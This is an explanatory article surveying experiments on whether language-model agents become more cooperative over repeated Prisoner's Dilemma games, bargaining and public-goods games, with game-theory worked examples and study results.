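# Do language-model agents become more cooperative when they interact repeatedly? Evidence from games, bargaining and markets

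## Repeated games, bargaining and the three ways an agent can adapt

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, takes actions as well as writing text. It may make offers, set prices, place orders or operate other software. Companies first built these agents to work alone for a single user. Increasingly, an agent deals with agents acting for other people, and its results depend on their choices as much as on its own. Two purchasing agents may compete for the same stock, or a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may haggle every week over the same supply contract. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers still build and test their systems in isolation.

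Researchers study how language-model agents interact by placing them in games, simulated negotiations and small artificial markets, often for many rounds. They are interested in repetition because of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two parties who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to cooperate that parties who meet only once lack, and game theorists can calculate when that reason is strong enough to sustain cooperation. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models act on it.

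### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, which benefits the pair at a cost to oneself, or to defect, which benefits oneself at the pair's expense. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested language models with these payoffs (the first number in each cell goes to player A):

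| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore earns one point more by defecting, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

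Recent models play a single round much as this reasoning predicts. When told to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected in the one-round dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues set them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of them.

Now let the same two players meet again. After each round another follows with some fixed chance, the continuation probability, written δ. Suppose each player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

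2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

points in total. A player who defects now takes 3 points at once and 1 point in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first total is at least as large as the second when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A defector gains one point today and loses one point in each later round, so the threat works if the players expect at least one more round on average. Tewolde and colleagues used a continuation probability of 0.8 in their main experiments, which is well above the threshold and gives an expected match length of five rounds.

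The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone. A harsher punishment could not lower the threshold, since a player who defects every round always gets at least 1 point a round.

Permanent defection is a crude punishment because one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is a milder rule that cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. It became famous after the political scientist Robert Axelrod, around 1980, invited anyone interested to submit strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played them against one another in a round robin. Tit-for-tat won that tournament and the second one on its total score across all matches, although it cannot outscore its co-player in any single match because it defects only after the co-player has. With the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players are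 also in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. But if one of them defects by accident, they then take turns defecting. One gets 3 points and the other 0 in each round, so they average 1.5 points a round instead of 2.

The general result about such arrangements is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version. They showed that if the players care enough about the future, an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game can produce any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. This always holds with two players, and with more players under a technical condition. A high probability that the game continues has the same effect as caring about the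 future.

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes this result allows, and some of the others are lopsided. Suppose A cooperates every round while B defects in every third round, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. Over three rounds, A collects 2 + 2 + 0 points and B collects 2 + 2 + 3, or about 1.33 and 2.33 a round. Both averages are higher than the 1 point a round from mutual defection, so if δ is high enough, the pattern can hold and A keeps cooperating despite B's regular defections.

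Permanent defection by both players also remains an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. Against a co-player who will always defect, a player who cooperates scores one point less each round than by defecting and gains nothing in return. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible among self-interested players, but not certain. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that proving a cooperative equilibrium exists does not show whether a language model will recognise it, select it or carry it out correctly.

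This argument fails when the players know which round is last. In the final round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. With a fixed and known number of rounds, the only equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore defection throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin note, however, that experiments and anecdote both suggest that people often cooperate when the number of rounds is finite but large. One explanation is that players are unsure about each other. If there is even a small chance that the other player follows some reciprocal rule regardless of self-interest, a player can do better by cooperating for a long while. A prompt that announces "round 9 of 10" therefore sets a different problem from one that gives a continuation probability, even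 if the payoffs are identical.

### Bargaining over a surplus

In bargaining, neither side gains unless both agree on terms. Suppose a good costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. A deal creates a surplus, or total gain, of 60, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. At a price of 70, each side gains 30. At a price of 95, the seller gains 55 and the buyer 5. Both deals are equally efficient, because efficiency is the share of the possible joint gain that the agents realise, however they divide it. If they fail to agree, they lose the full 60. A pair that reaches a deal in eight out of ten such bargains therefore has an efficiency of 80%.

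Every price between 40 and 100 can be an equilibrium. If the seller will accept nothing below 95, the buyer does best to pay 95, since a gain of 5 is better than none. Likewise, the seller does best to accept 45 if the buyer will pay no more. But if the seller holds out for 95 and the buyer for 45, there is no sale unless one of them gives way.

Breakdowns are harder to avoid when one party doesn't know how much the other values the good. If the seller thinks the good is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60 to the buyer, asking just under 60 guarantees a sale and a gain of about 20. Asking just under 100 gains about 60 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of 30. The seller therefore does better with the higher price, but loses the sale whenever the buyer values the good at 60. The pair realises an average surplus of 30 out of a possible 40, an efficiency of 75%, even though neither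 party has made an error. Hammond and colleagues explain that, in general, an agent unsure of its counterpart must trade a more favourable demand against the risk of refusal. They add that more capable AI may not remove such losses by default, because the losses come from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

Repetition could make bargaining deals easier or harder to reach. Each side learns about the other's limits from what it accepts and refuses, which should help them close later deals. But a buyer who pays 95 in the first episode also shows that it is willing to pay 95, and a buyer who foresees this may refuse good offers early to look tougher later. Experiments therefore need to measure efficiency and the division of the surplus separately.

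### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by the objectives of the agents and of the people around them. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal and still fail to act together. To demonstrate this, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on different driving customs. One yielded to emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling to the left, as in India. Although their goals didn't conflict, the mismatched pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

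The same survey defines conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be improved for some of them without harming the rest. Mutual defection and a failed negotiation over a surplus of 60 both count. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. Two sellers who both keep prices high are cooperating in the same sense as players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the threat of a permanent price war can keep them cooperating by the same arithmetic. Their customers pay more as a result and would be better off if the cooperation failed.

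Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes because their own objectives lead them away from the desired result.

Some harms fit none of these categories. When A cooperates and B defects, A gets 0 and B gets 3, and no other cell of the table would make A better off without making B worse off. This isn't a conflict by the survey's definition, even though B has exploited A. The sale at 95 isn't a conflict either, for the same reason. An experiment that counted only conflict would miss both harms.

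### Prompt, selection and training

A group of agents can change its behaviour over time in three ways, and the mechanisms have little in common.

The quickest way for an agent to adapt is in-context adaptation. A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while the model is in use, but its prompt can change at every call. In a repeated game, the software around the model adds the earlier moves to the prompt before each new round, and the model responds to them. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, included the last three rounds. In some set-ups, the agent also writes notes and carries them into the next episode. In each case the adaptation depends on the text in the prompt, so the model returns to its original behaviour if that text is removed.

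Selection changes the makeup of a population, even if no individual agent changes. Strategies or models with higher payoffs become more common, while those with lower payoffs disappear. Tewolde says the real-world counterpart is that agents with higher payoffs are copied, selected or used more often. His group simulated this for 1,000 steps using a standard rule from evolutionary game theory, in which each model's share of the population grows or shrinks according to its payoff against the current mix of models.

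Selection can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the starting mix of players, even if no player changes its rule. Suppose some players use tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, with the payoffs above and a continuation probability of 0.8. Over a whole match, two tit-for-tat players expect 10 points each, and two defectors expect 5 each. When the types meet, the defector expects 7 and the tit-for-tat player 4. If the types are equally common and meet at random, tit-for-tat players average 7 points and defectors 6, so tit-for-tat spreads and cooperation rises. If fewer than 25% of players use tit-for-tat, defectors earn more and take over.

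Training changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, a program lets the model act, scores the result and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The new behaviour persists in later games even when the prompt is empty. Hammond and colleagues compare this kind of adjustment to the development of a single organism. They see a parallel to natural selection in how developers and users choose which models to keep. They note that software can change in both ways far faster than living things can, and that its behaviour can change even faster through the prompt.

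An experiment may combine these routes, but evidence about one route does not carry over to another. For example, a model may learn from the prompt to trust a reliable partner, but selection may eliminate that same model when most partners are unreliable.

### Adapting to a co-player, or influencing one

The simplest standard for adaptation is the best response, the choice that earns the most given what the co-player does. This choice depends on whether the agent is responding to a single move or to a strategy for the whole game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a single move is always to defect. But if the co-player uses tit-for-tat and δ is above 1/2, the best response is to cooperate every round, because each move the agent makes affects the co-player's next one.

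Learning theorists often use regret as a measure of how well an agent has adapted. Write u(a, b) for the agent's payoff when it plays a and the co-player plays b, and let a(t) and b(t) be the actual moves in round t. After T rounds the regret is

R(T) = maxₐ Σ u(a, b(t)) − Σ u(a(t), b(t)),

where both sums run over the rounds from 1 to T. The first term is the score of the best single action, played every time against the moves the co-player in fact made. The second is the agent's real score. An agent has low regret if R(T)/T approaches zero as the rounds go on, so that in hindsight no fixed action would have done noticeably better.

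In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best fixed action is always defection, which would have earned the agent exactly one more point in each round where it cooperated. The agent's regret is therefore the number of rounds in which it cooperated, and its average regret is its rate of cooperation, so an agent with low regret rarely cooperates.

Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 200 points. Its regret is 100 because, under the formula, defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 300. An agent that always defects earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 102, and has a regret of zero. The defector scores better on regret despite earning about half as much, because the formula holds the co-player's moves fixed, as if tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating with a defector. Holding those moves fixed is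 sensible when the co-player does not react, as with a random sequence of prices.

Standard training also overlooks this. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) observe that developers train agents as though all other agents were part of a fixed environment, and that small neural networks trained this way on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tend to end up always defecting. The alternative is opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses actions for their effect on what another agent learns. LOLA, a 2018 algorithm, added a model of the co-player's learning to the agent's own updates, and the agents learned to play tit-for-tat. It required too much computation to be practical for language models. When Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, nobody had really applied such methods to language-model agents. Piche and colleagues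 have since adapted a related method that requires less computation.

A supplier who answers late payment with late delivery may teach a customer to pay on time, but a stronger party can use the same kind of influence to teach a weaker one to accept a bad deal. This happens in the pattern where B defects every third round and A does best to submit. Hammond and colleagues expect coercion and extortion, among other forms of conflict, from more advanced agents.

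Suppose one pair of models cooperates in 95% of first rounds and 95% of hundredth rounds, while another pair rises from 20% to 60%. The first pair cooperates more, but only the second has become more cooperative during the interaction. The first pair's steady rate has more than one possible explanation. Training may have led the models to cooperate with anybody, or they may cooperate from the start because they expect further rounds. If they cooperate because they expect further rounds, that is a real effect of repetition, even though their cooperation never rises. Running the same models in a single round helps to separate these explanations. So does replacing one of them with a co-player that always defects. A model that reciprocates will soon stop cooperating, while one that cooperates with anybody will continue and lose a point every round.

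## Two models play the Prisoner's Dilemma again and again

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; later version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) was the first large study of language models in repeated games. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played one another in 144 different two-player, two-option games, with ten rounds per match. In each round, both models received the rules and the full record of earlier moves, then chose between options labelled F and J, so any adaptation happened in context.

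### GPT-4 after a single defection

GPT-4 scored well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly by defecting. The researchers paired it with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that one defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Game theorists call this permanent punishment grim trigger. Relabelling the options, changing their order and paying in dollars or coins made no difference.

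Defecting was also GPT-4's highest-scoring strategy, so its behavior doesn't necessarily show that it was unforgiving. The program cooperated from the second round whatever GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 knew how many rounds there were, so the only equilibrium was to defect throughout. When the researchers revealed the program's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. When they instead added a sentence to the prompt saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3.

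GPT-4 had more trouble with the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet, and neither gets anything from going alone. Suppose a shared evening gives 3 points to the person who prefers the chosen event and 2 to the other. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, which would give each an average of 2.5 points a round. Akata and colleagues programmed a co-player to alternate, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two chose the same event only every other round. With these payoffs, GPT-4 would average 1.5 points a round instead of 2.5.

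GPT-4 could detect the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the co-player's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, but its own choices still didn't match its predictions. When they asked it to predict before choosing, it began alternating in round 6. This evidence is thin because the researchers used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer every time, so each match amounts to little more than one observation. Still, the results separate the ability to predict a co-player's move from the ability to act on that prediction, which a score alone would not do.

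*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against co-players that moved at random. Overall, the models cooperated more than people do. Where conditions discouraged cooperation, most people defected from the start. The models cooperated at first and then mostly defected, much like grim trigger, so their cooperation fell across rounds. But a random co-player doesn't respond to forgiveness, so these matches can't show whether the models would have rebuilt cooperation with a willing partner.

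*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park et al., 2024) measured models' regret in decision problems and repeated games. In many of them, average regret shrank over the rounds. This is evidence that the models adapt in context, but not that they cooperate, because a player with low regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma rarely cooperates.

### Five models and their strategies

A record of moves often fits several strategies. Two models that cooperate for ten rounds might both be using tit-for-tat, or both might cooperate whatever the other does. To distinguish such strategies, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked every question 50 times. They labelled the options L and R and did not name the game in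 the prompt. Each model got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

Share of trials in which each model cooperated:

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After the co-player alone defected | After the model alone defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
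| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | about 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

GPT-4o's row matches grim trigger, the same rule GPT-4 seemed to follow in 2023. Claude's matches Forgiver, which punishes an exploiter for one round and then offers to cooperate again. Gemini's is close to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that scored well and changes one that scored badly. Llama's resembles a generous tit-for-tat that leaves some defections unpunished. None of these models cooperates unconditionally, so a fixed habit of cooperating can't explain these results.

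One added sentence could override all of this. When told to "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to defecting almost always. "Maximize your own number of points" had nearly the same effect on Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, although constant defection is a poor way to maximise points against a co-player that reciprocates. Cooperative instructions moved the models towards Forgiver or unconditional cooperation.

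Pal and colleagues also let the inferred strategies play one another in 15 round-robin tournaments, and Claude's won 12 of them. Its success was due as much to its opponents as to Forgiver itself. The other four models nearly always opened by cooperating, so Claude's strategy rarely met an opponent that would take advantage of it.

### Does the chance of another round matter?

Pal and colleagues told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. People cooperate less when the expected game is shorter. Among the models, only Gemini and GPT-5 did the same. Claude always used Forgiver and Llama always used grim trigger, whatever the probability. GPT-4o's behaviour varied, but not in a consistent direction.

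This failure is less serious than it sounds, because with these payoffs too, grim trigger can sustain cooperation down to a continuation probability of 0.5, the lowest value in the experiment. A model playing grim trigger therefore had no reason to change its strategy, and Llama's strategy was in fact an equilibrium at all four values. Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction, but their strategies weren't an equilibrium at any of the four.

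Claude's indifference is harder to defend. A co-player that always defects against Forgiver gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, the defector does better than a cooperator if there is any chance of the game ending. At a continuation probability of 0.5, always defecting against Claude yields an expected 7.3 points a match, compared with 6 for cooperating, and leaves Claude with 0 every other round.

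The researchers found something similar when they changed the payoffs. Players got 10 points each for mutual cooperation and x each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 + x and a lone cooperator got 0. As x rises towards 10, the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection shrinks. Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all became less forgiving as x rose, but Claude kept playing Forgiver for every x below 10. A player who always defects against Forgiver averages 5 + x points a round, so exploiting Claude earns more than cooperating with it once x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 points a round and Claude 4.5.

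A sharper test would use continuation probabilities below 0.5, where no threat can sustain full cooperation with the first set of payoffs. The closest evidence comes from Tewolde and colleagues, who compared repetition with three other mechanisms and found that recent models defected in single-round games. But they told the models to get the most points, and nearly the same instruction made three of Pal's five models defect in a repeated game. Some of the single-round defection may come from the instruction rather than the lack of future rounds.

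### A known last round

A player can see that defection pays in a known last round without a theory about the other player or reasoning backwards from the end. Pal and colleagues had their five models play real ten-round matches in every pairing. When the prompt specified "at least" ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. When it specified exactly ten, four still cooperated in every round, while GPT-5 defected only in the last round of each match. With the payoffs of the first experiment, GPT-5 would earn 32 points this way and its co-player 27, compared with 30 each from full cooperation.

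Newer models differ more from one another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and told them the number of rounds in every prompt. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round 9, but it never cooperated in round 10. Neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99–100% of first rounds and about 57% of last rounds, whereas people usually cooperate in 10–20% of last rounds. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate was below 3% in every round.

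Cooperation fell across rounds for nearly all the models that had started with any, but the declines have different causes. Gemini's sudden drop at the end is a response to the length of the game. Affonso interprets Claude's 57% cooperation rate in the last round as cooperation valued for its own sake, but notes that the model may not be inclined to reason backwards. The co-players may also explain Claude's decline. The larger models in the study played fixed programs, some of which always defect, rather than each other. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a co-player cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of last rounds if the programs had cooperated in about 60% of ninth rounds. Its fall from 99% may therefore be ordinary reciprocity towards programs that often defected, rather than a reaction to the end of the game.

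Cooperation did not unravel back to the first round in either study, although backward induction predicts that it would. The models that defected from the start, such as GPT-5 Nano, did so against every opponent.

### Developers and generations

Affonso's overall cooperation rates pool ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and several games for larger groups. The rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Flash models became more cooperative with each generation, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini.

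The pattern may not extend beyond small models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated at 48.4%. Comparing small with large models is also risky in this study. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and the fixed programs, with five trials per pairing, while the nine frontier models played only the programs, once each. Some of the gap between Claude Haiku's rate of about 40% and the larger Claude models' roughly 70% could therefore be due to their different co-players.

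### Adapting to the co-player

The clearest sign that a model adapts is that it treats co-players differently depending on how they behave. Opus 4.6 shows a very large difference in Affonso's data. GPT-5 Nano shows almost no difference, cooperating 2.1% of the time after its co-player cooperated and 1.0% after its co-player defected.

Affonso also calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they cooperated in under 3% of rounds that followed a defection, compared with 4–9% for most Claude models. This measure doesn't quite support the label, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect right after a defection and differ only once the co-player starts cooperating again.

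Llama 3.3 70B gave the strangest results, and either of two studies alone would have given a misleading picture of it. In Affonso's study, it cooperated in 14% of rounds after a co-player cooperated and 22% after one defected. But when Pal and colleagues tested it, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Affonso announced the number of rounds, pooled ten games and let earlier moves accumulate, while Pal and colleagues described a single previous round and asked for one letter.

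In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani of Microsoft entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies, many from Axelrod's original contests and the research that followed. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Over the rounds, the models settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative strategies and moved towards defection against hostile ones.

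In a second experiment, the co-player changed its strategy partway through. When a cooperative co-player began to defect, the models' cooperation immediately fell by about 20%, then slowly recovered. The researchers describe the recovery as a return to a balanced response, but cooperating more with a steady defector only lowers a model's score.

The comparison with people is not usable, because it involved only ten participants and the paper reports the result inconsistently. The models match or beat people at adapting according to the abstract, are slower according to the introduction, and are faster in the results table (3.7 rounds, against 5.4 for people). The paper also doesn't name the models. It shows only that some models in 2025 treated friendly and hostile strategies differently.

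*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, against harder co-players. Some were extortionate programs, which cooperate just often enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile, while keeping most of the gain for themselves. Against the harsher version, a player that always cooperates averages about 1.9 points a round and the program about 3.7. If the player always defects, both get 1. The player therefore scores nearly twice as much by always cooperating, but the program takes three-quarters of the combined gain over mutual defection. Other programs were generous and gave up points to keep cooperation going.

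Over 30 rounds, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous programs than with extortionate ones, and a small DeepSeek model did so 33 percentage points more often. Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated at similar rates with both. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with the extortionate programs, and more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, which makes it easy to take advantage of. Qwen's resistance to extortion also had a drawback, because pairs that ended up in mutual defection earned about 1 point a round each.

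Qwen's written reasoning suggests why it defected so readily. In one example, it assumed the co-player would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. This reasoning is correct for a single round, but over 30 rounds it ignores how each move affects the co-player's next one, as the regret formula also does. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous programs and with extortionate ones then widened from 53 points to 80, and its cooperation with the generous ones stayed high. So Qwen's lack of cooperation was partly due to maximizing its score for a single round rather than for the whole game. The reminder hardly affected Llama.

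### From one match to the next

Most of these experiments clear the record of play after each match, so cooperation cannot rise or fall from one match to the next.

Jung and colleagues let some experience carry over between episodes. They formed groups of five copies of a model, and every pair in a group played a ten-round match in each episode. The prompt contained anonymous records of earlier episodes and stated that the match would last exactly ten rounds. People in comparable experiments usually cooperate at first and then defect near the end. As they play more matches, the first defection comes earlier, because players learn to defect before their co-players do.

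The models showed no such clear decline. They often defected early for no obvious reason or switched back and forth, so the round of the first defection was a poor guide to when cooperation broke down. The models may not learn to anticipate the end as people do, or small models may play too erratically for this measure to detect such learning. These studies did not include the same test on a frontier model.

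The researchers then instructed two of the five copies to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. Among the other three, cooperation rose by 14 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek, and barely changed for Olmo. It fell by about 12 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma, and Gemma's first defection came almost three rounds sooner.

### Recall, habit and the size of the numbers

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model might repeat what it has read about the game instead of reasoning about it. Singh and colleagues named the game in their prompt and called the moves "cooperate" and "defect", so their results are open to this objection. Akata, Pal and Affonso used neutral labels, which make the game harder to recognize, though a model might still recognize the well-known payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

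Pal and colleagues found some evidence that the models do not rely on recall alone. They repeated their questions, giving the models the outcomes of the last two rounds instead of one. Researchers have written much less about this case, but Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced equilibrium strategies that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether models play differently when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. Scaling leaves the structure of the game unchanged, so a player who reasons from that structure and cares only about points should act exactly as before. The researchers tried ten scales, from one hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times as much, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5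 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 each played against itself, for 10,000 ten-round matches in total.

Cooperation shifted substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so the average over the five models doesn't describe any one of them. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt, though the comparison between languages is less clean because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. Reasoning from the structure of the game can't produce a scale effect under those assumptions. Matching the prompt to familiar text might produce one, and so might a human-like tendency to treat large stakes differently from small ones.

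Each agent's prompt also included a line calling it either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more as "selfish" agents than as "cooperative" ones. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as "cooperative" agents. The prompt described the game as a criminal interrogation, where a cooperative suspect might be one who talks to the police, which could partly explain why "selfish" agents sometimes cooperated more.

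Han and colleagues also found that a model's own previous move generally predicted its next move better than its partner's previous move did. This looks more like habit than reciprocity, although the line about personality may have encouraged the agents to be consistent. It also fits poorly with the strong reciprocity Opus 4.6 showed in Affonso's matches, though the models and co-players were different. Two copies of the same model that both repeat their own moves can cooperate for ten rounds without responding to each other, and only a co-player that changes its behaviour would reveal this.

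## Groups share a resource, a common cost or an enemy

In a two-player game, a player can respond to a defection by defecting, which hurts only the first defector. In a larger group, the same response also hurts everyone who cooperated. In the public goods game, for example, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The organiser multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, regardless of what each contributed.

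Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, put agents in groups of seven, gave each agent 20 tokens, and multiplied the contributed tokens by 1.6 before splitting them equally. If all seven contribute everything, the pool of 140 grows to 224 and each agent ends with 32 tokens. If none contribute, each ends with 20. If only one agent keeps its tokens, the pool of 120 grows to 192, so the six contributors end with 27.4 each and the free-rider with 47.4. Each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it, so an agent always earns more by keeping its tokens.

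Suppose one of the six contributors retaliates against the free-rider by contributing nothing in the next round. The free-rider loses 4.6 tokens, but so does each of the five remaining contributors, for a combined loss of about 23. Those contributors may also mistake the retaliation for more free-riding and stop contributing themselves.

The whole group's threat to stop contributing for good can still sustain full contributions among seven players if the continuation probability is at least 0.56, by the same calculation as for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With two players and the same multiplier, 0.25 is enough. Accidental failures to contribute are also more likely in larger groups. If each player forgets to contribute in 5% of rounds, at least one player forgets in about 10% of rounds in a pair and about 30% in a group of seven.

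Players can instead punish the free-rider directly, for instance with a fine. This spares the cooperators but creates a second dilemma, because the player who punishes gives up some of its own payoff while the whole group benefits.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let each agent choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group with sanctions and a group without them. The agent then decided how much to contribute. Each agent had another 20 tokens a round, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. The agents could not talk, and the researchers changed the agents' labels every round so that none could build a reputation.

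The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Some, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less | Payoff per round | Contributions over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | Rose and stayed high |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | Rose and stayed high |
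| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | Rose and stayed high |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | Rose and stayed high |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | Swung up and down |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | Stayed fixed |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | Stayed fixed |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | Swung up and down |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | Fell to zero |

People in a comparable experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They mostly enforced this by punishing, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments.

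The losses from punishment can exceed the gains from cooperation. Without punishment, an agent would earn 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token of the group's average contribution. For o3-mini at high effort, that comes to 47.5 tokens, but the agents earned 37.0. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must account for the difference. These agents contributed more than half their tokens but earned less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

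The researchers conclude that reasoning ability may impair cooperation. The o1-mini results support this, since the model's stated reason for contributing nothing was to maximise its own payoff. The rest of the evidence is weaker. All the reasoning models came from one company, and o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini had only one run each. Within o3-mini, contributions even rose with reasoning effort. In Affonso's games, newer models differed from one another at least as widely.

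### A shared fishery

An earlier experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), let agents talk. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a resource. In the fishery version, this is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught and then talk as a group. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

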